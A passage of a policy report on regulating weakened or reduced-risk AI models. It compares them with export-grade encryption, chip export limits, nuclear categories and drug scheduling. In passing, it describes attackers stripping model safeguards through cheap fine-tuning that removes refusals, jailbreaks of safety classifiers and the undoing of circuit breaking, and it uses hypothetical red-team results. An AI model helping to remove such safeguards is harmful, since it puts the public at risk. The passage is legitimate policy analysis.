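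Outdated software often stays in use, whether or not a government has weakened it. Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that between about 10% and 18% of the domains in their samples still supported TLS 1.0, which dates from 1999, or TLS 1.1. The lesson for AI is therefore modest. When a regulator exempts a variant, companies build it into other products, and ending the exemption later does not remove it from them. A regulator could require developers to plan for withdrawal from the start, though this would work much better for a hosted model than for published weights.

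### Where the comparison with AI fails

Export-grade encryption was less hazardous to American intelligence agencies because it protected its users less. The weakness that qualified it for the exemption also left its users easier to attack, so the policy moved risk from the government to the customers. Filtering an AI model, by contrast, should reduce the hazard of what it can help somebody do to others without creating a new hazard for its users. If a developer removes detailed virology from a model, a hospital that uses it for scheduling is no easier to attack.

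Export-grade encryption became more harmful as it became easier to break, and restoring its strength would have made its users safer. A reduced-risk AI model, by contrast, becomes more harmful if someone restores its capabilities, so evidence that weakened encryption hurt people is not evidence that weakened AI models will.

Cybersecurity is a partial exception, because defenders use AI models for protection. Fable 5's classifiers can leave a defender with an undetected flaw that the stronger model would have found. An attacker with access to an unrestricted model could then exploit it, much as criminals could read messages protected only by export-grade encryption. A regulator who gives lighter controls to a model with weakened cyber capabilities should weigh this loss of protection against the reduction in misuse and make sure that defenders can get the stronger version.

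Sorting users by nationality worked badly for encryption, as it did for Fable 5. Adrian concludes from the encryption rules that governments cannot assign cryptography by nationality, because internet traffic crosses borders and both ends of a connection have to support the same options. In both cases Americans ended up with less than the rules allowed them, because their encrypted connections were weakened and the Fable 5 service was suspended.

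## Slower chips and capped access to computing power

For reduced-compute variants, a regulator can allow exports of only slower chips or cap how much computing power a customer gets. The United States has tried both with China, and it earlier limited the speed of ordinary computers that could be exported.

In the 1990s, US rules measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second. In 1996, exporters could sell machines rated up to 7,000 to civilian buyers in China without an individual licence. The government raised this limit to 12,300 in 1999, 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in 2001 and 190,000 in 2002, about 27 times the 1996 figure. It had little choice, because mass-produced machines kept reaching the limit. In 1999, Apple advertised a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as a machine that the government classed as a weapon. Buyers could also link several permitted machines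 to match the power of one above the limit. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, concluded in 2000 that the system was ineffective.

### TPP and performance density

BIS measures an AI chip's speed as total processing performance, or TPP. AI chips mostly do multiply-accumulate operations, in which they multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. If M is the most of these a chip can do per second, in trillions, and b is the bit length of the operation, then

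TPP = 2 × M × b

The 2 is there because each operation is a multiplication and an addition. For three Nvidia chips working with 16-bit numbers:

- A100 (2020): 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992
- H100 (2022): 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832
- H20 (made for China after the 2023 rules): 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368

Including the bit length lets chips that work at different precisions be compared. The H100 does twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so its TPP is the same either way. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the inputs come from the manufacturer's performance claims, so an official can calculate TPP without testing the chip.

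Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. It is about 6.0 for the A100 (4,992 / 826), 19.4 for the H100 (15,832 / 814) and 2.9 for the H20 (2,368 / 814). BIS uses it because a limit on TPP alone would be easy to avoid. A manufacturer could split the H100's design into four smaller chips, each with a TPP of 3,958, below a limit of 4,800, and sell them as a set. But each chip would also have a quarter of the area, so its performance density would still be 19.4.

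Neither measure includes how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips or with its own memory. Both speeds affect what a buyer can do with the chip, and they vary among Nvidia's products.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link to other chips (GB per second) | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
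| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

### The A800 and H800

The first limit on AI chips, in October 2022, applied to exports to China of any chip with both a processing score of at least 4,800 (calculated like TPP) and a link speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Link speed was sensible to measure because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results, and slow links leave chips idle until those results arrive.

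Nvidia responded by slowing its chips' links to below the threshold without reducing their processing speed. It cut the A100's links from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result in China as the A800. It did the same with the H100, whose links ran at 900 gigabytes per second, and called that version the H800.

The rule's flaw was that it covered only chips that met both conditions, so a chip with slow enough links needed no licence however fast it calculated. The H800 was therefore legal, even though it had more than three times the TPP of the A100, which the rule had blocked.

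The best-known test of how much the slower links mattered is DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported training it on 2,048 H800s for about 2.8 million chip-hours, including the stages after pretraining. Its engineers designed the software around the links by limiting how many machines each token's data could travel to and overlapping calculation with communication. They also set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication, though they might have needed some of these even with faster links.

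DeepSeek needed mostly skilled engineering to restore what Nvidia had removed. A less capable company might have lost much more from the slower links. But the rule was aimed at China's best developers, who were the most able to work around it.

### The H20 and what it kept

BIS (2023) revised the controls with effect from November 17, 2023. It dropped link speed and required a licence for data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. This caught both the A800 and the H800. A lower band, with a lighter procedure for some destinations, covered chips with:

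- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia then offered the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. It fell below the first condition's threshold by 32 points of TPP, or 1.3%, and below the second's by about 10%. The H20 is again closely related to the H100, this time with most of its processing speed removed.

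The H20's lower speed made training harder but did not prevent it. A buyer needs about 6.7 H20s to match the peak speed of one H100, and together they use nearly four times as much electricity at full power. Training therefore costs more, and the buyer has more chips to connect and keep running. A company with enough money and electricity can still buy and run the extra chips, so a limit on speed works much better alongside a limit on quantity.

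The October 2023 rule missed memory bandwidth, which is very important for running a finished model. To write each token, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each takes up 35 gigabytes, so for a single user the most a chip can write is roughly its memory bandwidth divided by 35:

- H20: 4,000 / 35 = 114 tokens a second
- H100: 3,350 / 35 = 96 tokens a second

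By this calculation, the H20 is 19% faster than the H100 at the job, although it has only 15% of the H100's TPP. The H100 is faster when serving many users at once, because it can then use each reading of the weights for all of them, and processing speed becomes the bottleneck. But the H20 was still a much better chip for running models than its TPP suggested. Its strength at generating text became more important as developers turned to reasoning models, which write long passages before they answer, and to reinforcement learning, in which a model generates a lot of text during training.

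### The H20's licence and the H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's disclosure to investors, the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed, which the 2023 limits had missed. Three months later the government reversed course and said it would grant the licences. Nvidia then agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from these sales, a condition that does not affect what buyers can do with the chips.

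Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the reversal by saying that China would get only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. The H20 is weaker than the best chips Americans can buy, but it ran models exactly as well in July as it had in April.

BIS went further in January 2026 with the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The agency had previously reviewed applications to send advanced chips to China under a presumption of denial, as Baker McKenzie explains. The revision, published in the Federal Register, allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as the Nvidia H200 and the AMD MI325X.

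This policy does limit memory bandwidth, but the limit is high enough to allow the H200. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so it is better than the chip that Nvidia had to slow down for China in 2022. The AMD chip has a TPP of 20,919, which is 81 below the limit. BIS seems to have chosen the threshold to fit existing products, whereas Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with earlier rules.

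The H200 is "reduced" only by comparison with newer chips. Its TPP is 44% of the B200's and 29% of the B300's, both also made by Nvidia. BIS justified the change by arguing that controls should evolve with technology and that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. The first reason resembles the one for raising the computer limits of the 1990s, but many foreign buyers could then get machines near the limit from ordinary shops. Chinese companies in late 2026 still cannot buy enough chips of this quality at home, so the policy lets them buy chips they lack.

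Licence conditions cover some of what the performance limits leave out. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists several. The applicant must confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons-related uses, describe how the buyer screens its own customers, and name the remote users it intends to serve in China and seven other places. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the product.

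One condition caps the combined TPP of the exported chips at 50% of the TPP shipped to customers in the United States. This protects American buyers' share of the supply, but it is a weak limit on hazard because the cap rises with American sales. If American customers bought a million H200s, Chinese customers could receive up to half a million. Running together at 40% of their peak speed, those chips would perform 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's and New York's laws, in about six days.

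### Limits on a customer's total

Chips are easy to combine, so a second approach counts the total computing power one customer gets. BIS adds up the TPP of the chips and calls the sum "aggregate TPP".

The AI Diffusion Rule, published as BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* in January 2025 but never enforced, would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, with an exception for small orders. A customer outside China and the other arms-embargoed countries could have received up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, which the White House described as roughly 1,700 advanced chips (1,699 H100s at 15,832 TPP each). According to JD Supra, buyers would have had to certify that they met the terms, and sellers would have had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s.

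The exception had an obvious weakness because it counted chips shipped to a customer, whereas Chinese companies were increasingly renting chips in other countries. A company that could not buy the most advanced chips could still pay a data centre in Malaysia to run its work on them. BIS had advised that its regulations did not cover computing power provided as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

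BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, 2026, is meant to close this route. An exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre outside the United States that gives covered companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Covered companies are those headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or any of 21 other arms-embargoed countries, including Russia and Iran. The rule makes no exception for small sellers, and BIS decides applications case by case.

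A data centre can give such companies 757 H100s before the rule applies, since 12,000,000 / 15,832 is just under 758. For the newer B200, with a TPP of 36,000, the limit is 333. The count falls as chips improve because the rule limits total computing power rather than the number of chips.

Three features make the cap harder to avoid than a limit on shipments:

- Linked sites count together. If several data centres share work or data as a unified whole, BIS adds up the access they provide, even when only a digital connection joins them. An operator therefore can't put 700 H100s in each of three connected buildings and stay below the cap.
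- Later changes count too. If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the cap after it has received its chips, its owner or operator needs a licence. This works like the restoration clause for weakened pathogens, because the duty falls on whoever makes the change.
- Ignorance is a poor defence. An exporter has to ask how the data centre checks its own customers, and if the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use unless it resolves the doubt first.

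Data centres that already exceeded the cap have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Earlier Commerce guidance on Chinese companies outside China, by contrast, did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

The wording leaves some doubt about whose access BIS counts. Several law firms say the threshold applies to what covered "companies" receive, which suggests that ten Chinese start-ups renting 100 H100s each at the same site would together exceed it. But BIS's introduction refers to computing power provided to "an entity", which could mean that each start-up has a separate allowance.

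BIS may also lack the legal authority for parts of the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority, and that the bill has not become law. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS now claims that part of the control is not new, because an existing rule on exports "for an entity" in China has always covered data centres where such a company uses more than half of the computing power. Companies that had relied on the earlier advice about cloud services may find that hard to accept.

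### What a customer below the cap could train

Suppose a Chinese company is the only covered customer of a data centre and rents 757 H100s there. Assume that it uses them all year, trains with 16-bit numbers, and gets 40% of the chips' peak speed, which is a reasonable figure for a well-run project. Each H100 has a peak of about 989.5 trillion operations per second, so the total is

757 × (989.5 × 10^12) × 0.40 × 31,536,000 seconds ≈ 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP

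This is just below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and about a tenth of the American states' threshold of 10^26. With 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek used for much of V3's training, the total could be nearly twice as high, which would pass the EU's threshold. Running 757 H100s for a year provides 6.6 million chip-hours. DeepSeek reported using less than half that many to train V3, so a company with comparable engineers could train a similar model in about five months without anyone needing a licence.

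V3 was one of the best open-weight models when it came out, but by late 2026 a model of that standard is well behind the leaders. The cap therefore prevents a company from training a model from scratch at the scale of the current leaders, unless it finds much more efficient methods or other sources of computing power. BIS says the cap is meant to keep companies from getting enough computing power to train or run advanced models.

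The cap does very little about smaller jobs, including most of the restoration methods described so far. At $2 per chip-hour, a $50 fine-tuning run takes 25 chip-hours, which 757 H100s could finish in two minutes. The same chips could also run many copies of a model somebody else has trained, so the cap would not hinder a group that wants to use an open-weight model for cyberattacks. A model that uses 37 billion parameters per token needs about 7.4 × 10^10 operations to write each token. Even at 10% of peak speed, the chips could write about a million tokens a second, enough for 20,000 copies writing 50 tokens a second each.

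As with limits on fine-tuning compute, no practical cap could catch a $50 job, so a regulator shouldn't assume a customer is harmless because it is below the cap. Computing limits can restrict the development of new frontier models and very large-scale use of them, but regulators have to address the danger from existing models by controlling the models themselves.

### Gaps in the cap

A company could split its work among unrelated data centres, much as a customer can split a DNA order among suppliers. If it connects the rented chips itself, the sites may legally be "linked", but each operator sees only its own share and may not know about the rest. This would help with a modest project but could do little to replace what Chinese companies rent now. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that they rent the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s in clusters large enough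 for advanced training. To stay below the cap, they would have to spread that computing power across nearly 1,600 separate sites. Training one large model across many distant sites is also slow, because the links between them are far worse than those of the H800.

Data centres in the United States are an easier alternative, since chips installed there have never been exported. As of December 2026, the text of the rule does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this.

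The rule also exempts computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", which choose what products or videos to show people. The definition excludes anything that generates new content, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. The exemption makes sense because ranking videos does not create the danger that the rule addresses. But an operator can switch the same chips to training a language model by running different software. As with a model whose hazardous abilities are easy to restore, restoring the hazardous use takes almost no effort, so the restriction works only if BIS can see what the chips are doing. The exemption could cover a large amount of computing power. ChinaTalk notes that one operator of big Malaysian data centres gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, which ChinaTalk thinks is probably ByteDance.

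Every version of the controls is vulnerable to smuggling. US authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a company that reportedly spent at least $7.5 billion on Nvidia chips. For this reason, the November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent company in the United States and the exporter reports the shipment.

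### Do sales slow Chinese developers or help them?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that China should stay dependent on American technology instead of developing chips that the United States can't control. On this view, selling a less capable chip is safer than selling none, because it takes customers away from Chinese manufacturers such as Huawei. The argument could be right even though Nvidia profits from the sales.

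It assumes that Chinese companies would buy Nvidia's chips instead of Huawei's. *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, casts doubt on this. Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026, far fewer than Chinese companies wanted. As long as Huawei can sell everything it makes, an imported H200 mostly adds to China's total computing power. It replaces a Huawei chip only if demand falls or Huawei's production catches up.

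It is also unclear whether Beijing would let the dependence continue. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a congressional commission on China, says the Chinese government has already decided to build or steal the technology, whatever the United States sells. This partly fits China's behaviour in 2025, when officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 after Washington reopened sales. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, thinks tighter controls could make Chinese companies work harder on their own chips, but she expects results to take a while. Her view supports Huang's position on the long run and his opponents' position on the next few years.

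DeepSeek's success in training V3, a strong model, on reduced chips is better evidence against the 2022 limit than against chip controls in general, though it is often cited as proof that the controls failed. The H800 had the H100's full processing speed, so V3 shows what good engineers can do with slower links but not with a sixth of the processing speed. Newer Chinese models may not have been trained on reduced chips. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200) in six leading models from four Chinese companies. The companies could only have rented or smuggled those chips. If the analysis is right, those models are little evidence of how far a company could get with the H20 alone.

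A better test may be under way. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that DeepSeek was training its next main model, V5, on Huawei's chips. Success would show that Chinese hardware can support training on this scale, but not that China has enough of that hardware.

Several Chinese companies seem to be short of computing power. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Journal that shortages had repeatedly slowed their research over the past year. DeepSeek began limiting the length of documents its chatbot would read in November, and Moonshot suspended new subscriptions after releasing Kimi K3 in July. These restrictions on customers are ambiguous evidence, because popularity can also cause shortages. The engineers' accounts are more direct evidence that hardware is holding back research, but they don't show how much of the shortage is due to export controls and how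 much to fast-growing demand.

Estimates of the November rule's effect depend on how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk puts it at about a fifth of China's total and a third of what is suitable for training the most advanced models. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated 24% of the total, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. The two estimates of the total share are close, but in April ChinaTalk put it at more than a third of the total, so neither is very reliable.

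ChinaTalk then models how much later China's computing power for advanced training would reach a given level because of the rule. Every ten percentage points of rented computing power that the rule actually stops adds a little more than a month to this delay by the end of 2028, so stopping half would put China five or six months behind where it would otherwise have been. Licences, smuggling, the recommender exemption and weak enforcement would all shorten the delay. Weak enforcement is a real possibility because, according to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule that BIS now has to enforce.

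The delay in Chinese models' capabilities would probably be shorter than the delay in computing power, and ChinaTalk gives distillation and stolen weights as reasons. Even so, a company needs a lot of chips to offer a distilled or stolen model to millions of users, and the cap is low enough to also affect service at that scale.

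## Same controls, lighter controls or exemption

An exporter can calculate whether a chip falls within the US limits, while a laboratory that wants a weakened pathogen excluded from the select agent rules has to submit data and wait for a committee to decide. Either procedure can free a variant from control, but they differ in who bears the burden of proof and how they treat unexamined variants. A legislature can use four main legal forms for reduced-risk AI models, alone or in combination.

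### Four legal forms

| Form | Who has to prove what | How fast it works | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic coverage, with exclusion on application | The developer has to show that the variant is safe enough | Controls apply at once, but each exclusion takes time | Applications pile up and harmless variants stay controlled |
| Numerical cut-off | The regulator has to justify the number once, and developers then only have to measure | At once | Companies design to the threshold, and the number goes out of date |
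| Graded levels | The developer has to show which level the variant belongs in | Quickly if measurements define the levels, slowly if officials judge each case | A boundary is in the wrong place, or the regulator neglects a level |
| Exemption with a duty to report changes | The regulator has to show that a variant has become dangerous | Users get the variant at once, but controls come late | People who make dangerous changes don't report them |

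Automatic coverage is the safest option when a mistake would be permanent, because variants that nobody has examined stay controlled. It works for pathogens partly because few people apply for exemptions. The select agent committee received 79 requests in 15 years, whereas Hugging Face hosted over 80,000 modified versions of Llama at the end of 2024. An AI regulator could use automatic coverage only for a narrow group, such as variants that a developer makes from its own controlled model.

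With a numerical cut-off, the regulator settles the question of hazard once, when it sets the number. Companies with the same figure are treated the same, and they can tell without legal advice whether the controls apply. But this is fair only if the number measures hazard well, and training compute measures it poorly for distilled and filtered models. The EU's AI Act softens its compute cut-off by letting developers argue that a model above it does not pose systemic risk.

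An exemption with a duty to report is the least burdensome option. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) similarly requires advance notice and confirmation of receipt for shipments of natural uranium above 500 kilograms. If the confirmation doesn't arrive, somebody knows to look for the uranium. But when a person restores the hazardous capabilities of a model they have downloaded, nobody is waiting for a report, so the regulator can't tell from a missing report whether anything has happened.

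### The three nuclear security categories

Graded levels are best developed in the rules for protecting nuclear material against theft. The NRC sorts material by its "strategic significance", meaning its potential for use in nuclear weapons, which is high in Category I, moderate in Category II and low in Category III. NRC's *Appendix M to Part 110* gives these limits for uranium that has not been in a reactor, counting only the uranium-235 in it:

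| Enrichment | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or more | 5 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 5 kg | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| 10% to under 20% | Never | 10 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 10 kg |
| Above natural, under 10% | Never | Never | 10 kg or more |

Nuclear material can change category in three ways, one of which is a change in quantity. For example, combining two Category II batches of highly enriched uranium, each containing 3 kilograms of uranium-235, puts the material in Category I.

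Dilution can also reduce the controls. Six kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 90% is in Category I. Blended down to 19%, the same 6 kilograms falls to Category III. At 9% it is below all the categories, and only "prudent management practice" applies. The two-level drop at 19% is generous, since nine-tenths of the work of enriching the material to 90% has already been done, but the categories are meant to stop thieves, and few thieves could do the rest.

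The third way is by irradiation. Used reactor fuel gives off so much radiation that stealing it is very dangerous. Fuel that started in Category I or II may therefore drop one level, but only while its radiation exceeds 1 gray per hour at one metre. A regulator could likewise lower the level of a served model for as long as tests show that its safety classifier works. The classifier's protection is less predictable, though, because someone could find a jailbreak at any time, whereas physicists can calculate when fuel will lose its protection.

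Category II shows how a regulator can neglect a level. According to the NRC, its security rules for this category date from 1979. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the agency ordered extra measures for fuel facilities in Categories I and III. Only research and other non-power reactors held Category II quantities at the time, and the agency dealt with them through individual letters. It never developed extra measures for the category as a whole.

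That mattered little until companies began designing reactors to run on uranium enriched to just under 20%, which can never be in Category I, whatever the quantity. The NRC's June 2026 proposal would require sites with this material to detect theft promptly and delay bulk theft. It would also let the agency add or remove measures at a particular site according to the risk, without rewriting the category. An earlier NRC rulemaking would have added a "dilution factor" to the criteria, according to workshop slides published by GAIN (2021), a US programme that supports nuclear innovation.

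### How hydrocodone combinations lost their lighter treatment

American drug law sorts controlled drugs into five schedules, and Schedule II is the strictest for drugs that doctors can prescribe. In 1971 the law put hydrocodone, an opioid painkiller, in Schedule II. But it put products with up to 15 milligrams of hydrocodone per tablet in Schedule III if they also contained a therapeutic amount of a non-narcotic active ingredient, such as acetaminophen (paracetamol). Congress had in effect used a numerical cut-off to give a diluted variant lighter controls. Patients could refill a Schedule III prescription up to five times in six months, whereas Schedule II allows no refills.

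The Drug Enforcement Administration's (DEA's) *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2014), the rule that ended this treatment, describes a slow process. After receiving a petition to move the combinations to Schedule II, the DEA asked the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) for a scientific evaluation in 2004. HHS recommended against the move in 2008, and the DEA asked again in 2009 with more data. In 2012 Congress ordered a public meeting, and in January 2013 an expert panel voted 19 to 10 for the stricter schedule. HHS then changed its recommendation, and the move took effect on October 6, 2014, ten years after the first request to HHS and 43 years after the law had created the lighter category.

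The DEA's deciding evidence came from people's actual use of the drugs: surveys of drug use, calls to poison centres, emergency visits, admissions for addiction treatment, and deaths. The DEA could not compare the combinations with pure hydrocodone, because no such product was on the American market until March 2014, so it used oxycodone, a similar opioid already in Schedule II. It concluded that people abused the combinations and oxycodone at largely similar rates.

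Some opponents argued that the small doses had never contributed to addiction and that the acetaminophen discouraged abuse. But a limit per tablet does not stop anyone from taking several tablets, and doctors wrote nearly 137 million prescriptions for the combinations in 2013. The DEA also cited an estimate that patients on low doses of opioids from a single prescriber accounted for 20% of prescription overdoses. Low doses are therefore not harmless, but the estimate also partly supports the opponents, because these patients were 80% of everyone prescribed opioids. Patients on high doses from a single prescriber were 10% and accounted for 40% of overdoses, so their risk per person was about 16 times as high.

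The case shows the risk of putting the burden of proof on the regulator of AI variants. The DEA needed a decade even though it had national data on deaths and treatment, which no AI regulator has. The case also shows that a variant's total harm depends on how many people use it, as the formula for expected harm implies. A weak model on millions of phones may therefore deserve more attention than its score alone would warrant.

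### Modified aircraft and altered medicines

Aviation and medicines law both cover changes to products that a regulator has already approved. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines them as possible templates for regulating companies that modify another developer's AI model.

In the United States and the EU, an aircraft design needs a type certificate before anyone can use it commercially. A company that wants to modify a certified aircraft, for example by fitting winglets to save fuel, needs a supplemental certificate. It has to test how the change affects the whole aircraft, because a part that is sound on its own can still make a plane unsafe. Regulators treat a change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on properties such as weight, balance, structural strength and reliability. They may require a new type certificate for a very extensive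 change, such as a fundamental redesign of the flight control software.

Medicines law is similar. In the EU and UK, a manufacturer can make a minor change to an approved drug by notifying the regulator, but needs advance approval for a change that could affect safety, quality or effectiveness. A company that makes a generic copy has to show that the copy is equivalent to the original. In the United States, equivalence includes having the same active ingredient, dosage form and strength.

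The most useful rule for AI is that whoever modifies a product must test the whole modified product. A regulator should apply this rule to an adapter and its base model together. Graded duties are also useful, but the grades have to depend on the effect of a change. An aircraft engineer can usually predict which properties a new part will alter, but with AI models, $200 of fine-tuning can remove every refusal, while a much larger run on legal documents may change nothing that matters.

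Two parts of these systems apply poorly to AI. Both systems start from an original that a regulator has approved, but most AI models never go through such an approval. The test for generic drugs also doesn't suit the maker of a reduced-risk variant, who has to show that the variant is less hazardous than the original. The test better suits a company that later modifies an exempt variant and could keep the exemption by showing that its version is no more dangerous than that variant.

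Williams and colleagues also look at EU rules for food and chemicals. Food businesses must be able to name who supplied a product to them and who they supplied it to. AI developers could easily record which model they started from and how they changed it, but someone who publishes weights does not know who downloads them. Sellers of certain chemicals that can be used in bombs must check that buyers have a legitimate purpose and report suspicious transactions. The same requirements would work for a developer who sells access to a model or to fine-tuning.

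Williams and colleagues use these cases to sketch a rule for modified AI models. It would apply only if the original model was already regulated, and only if the modifier had knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or had other reasons to think the risk might now be unacceptable. The modifier would have to register, then show either that the risk was still acceptable or that they had taken measures against it. Modifiers could be exempt if the original developer had shown that the model could not pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards.

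The condition about safeguards improves on compute thresholds because it covers a $50 fine-tuning run to remove refusals. It would miss some accidents, such as when fine-tuning for a harmless purpose undoes circuit breaking without the developer noticing. The paper suggests treating a marked gain in capability on tasks used in high-risk fields as one sign of unacceptable risk. Testing for this could catch these accidents, but only if the developer runs the test.

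### Review, expiry and released copies

Whichever option a regulator picks, someone has to be able to reopen the decision. American drug law lets any interested party petition to move a drug between schedules. An AI rule could give outside researchers the same right, so that someone who cheaply restores an exempt model's hazardous capabilities can force a review. The hydrocodone petition suggests that the regulator should then have a deadline, perhaps 30 days for a served model. Other sensible triggers for a review are a significant modification, a serious incident, and the release of a public model or adapter that makes the variant more dangerous when the two are combined. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for reporting adverse events, since even well-designed policies will not prevent every harm.

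Scheduled reviews are also necessary, because limits tend to stay where they are. The Gesetzblatt der DDR (1987), East Germany's law gazette, printed the table of nuclear categories from a 1980 international convention. The table's kilogram limits for uranium and plutonium match those the NRC lists today. Keeping the limits fixed may be right for uranium, whose physics doesn't change, although the dispute over fuel just below 20% suggests otherwise. Methods for restoring AI models change much faster. A regulator could reasonably review the restoration budget and the attack methods every six months, and the danger threshold T every few years.

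A legislature can also make a rule expire. Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a trade blog, noted in February that an NRC rule on securing radioactive materials would expire on January 8, 2027, and that a planned revision should extend it by five years. Whoever wants to keep an expiring rule has to act, which means the supporters of a control or the developer who benefits from an exclusion. For reduced-risk variants, it is better to let the exclusion expire, because the developer knows the date, has the test results and has a reason to apply in time.

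Regulators who change the rules also have to deal with what is already in circulation. The NRC's proposal would not require sites that comply with the current Category II rules to change anything. The DEA applied the stricter schedule to everyone who handled the combinations, 45 days after publishing its rule. A regulator can do that with medicines, and patients eventually use up the tablets they already have.

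If a regulator ends a published model's exclusion from controls, it can order the developer and hosting sites to stop distributing the model, and tell companies to replace it in their products by a set date. Existing copies of the weights can be used indefinitely, so the regulator should assume that attackers keep theirs and count the model as available to them when it judges later releases. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can apply the new decision to every user within days.

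### Three invented variants

Suppose a regulator sets the danger threshold T at 20% and receives these test results for three variants. The modest attacker has $10,000 and a month, and the well-funded attacker has $250,000 and an expert's help.

| Variant | As released | Modest attacker | Well-funded attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model with published weights | 4% | 13% | 27% |
| Served model with classifiers | 6% | 14% | 24%, until the developer repaired the flaw four days later |
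| Small distilled model for phones | 8% | 16% | 18%, with a margin of error of 4 points |

The filtered model is the best candidate for automatic coverage with exclusion on application, because nobody can undo its release. Reasonable regulators would differ over which attacker to plan for. The best argument for refusing the exclusion is that once one person has spent $250,000 restoring the model, they can publish the result and everyone else can get it for free.

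The best argument for granting the exclusion is that a well-funded attacker has other options. If the same money would raise an existing open model to 27%, refusing the exclusion would burden hospitals and universities without making attacks harder. It would also show developers that filtering brings them no legal benefit. The regulator can check this by spending the same amount on existing open models. If they stay well below 27%, the case for refusing the exclusion is stronger, and the developer should make the filtering harder to reverse before publishing the weights.

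Graded levels of control suit the served model. Both regulators would put its weights at the highest level, but they would disagree about the service. The strict regulator would point out that the flaw was open for four days, that an attacker may need only one answer, and that the developer cannot take it back. It would therefore limit access to vetted users until the model has withstood well-funded testers for some months.

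A lenient regulator would reply that the modest attacker never got above 14% and that the repair took four days. Vetting every user would also keep the model from many defenders who need it, as the suspension of Fable 5 did. Lighter controls are easier to justify here than for published weights, because the regulator can tighten them the same day if another flaw appears. They should be conditional on flaws being reported promptly and on outside testing, so that the developer is not the only judge of its own classifiers.

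An exemption with a duty to report may be enough for the distilled model. It stays below 20% in both attacks, even after its developer removed its refusals and fine-tuned it as an attacker would. Many companies will make models like this one, and applying the full duties to each would take time the regulator needs for more capable models.

There is still a serious case for strict treatment. With a margin of error of 4 points, the true figure for the well-funded attacker could be as high as 22%. The model will be on millions of phones and cannot be recalled, and a better method of fine-tuning might add the missing points within a year. A regulator who remembers hydrocodone will also worry that a weak product can do a lot of harm when very many people have it.

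Part of this disagreement is about a measurement, which more testing could settle. Repeating the test until the margin of error falls to 1 point would probably show whether the result is clearly below the threshold or too close to it. The developer should pay for those tests before the release, because afterwards the regulator could only stop new copies. If the figure stays at 18%, the regulator could exempt only this version, on condition that the developer names the teacher model, discloses the student's starting weights and reports any later version that scores higher.
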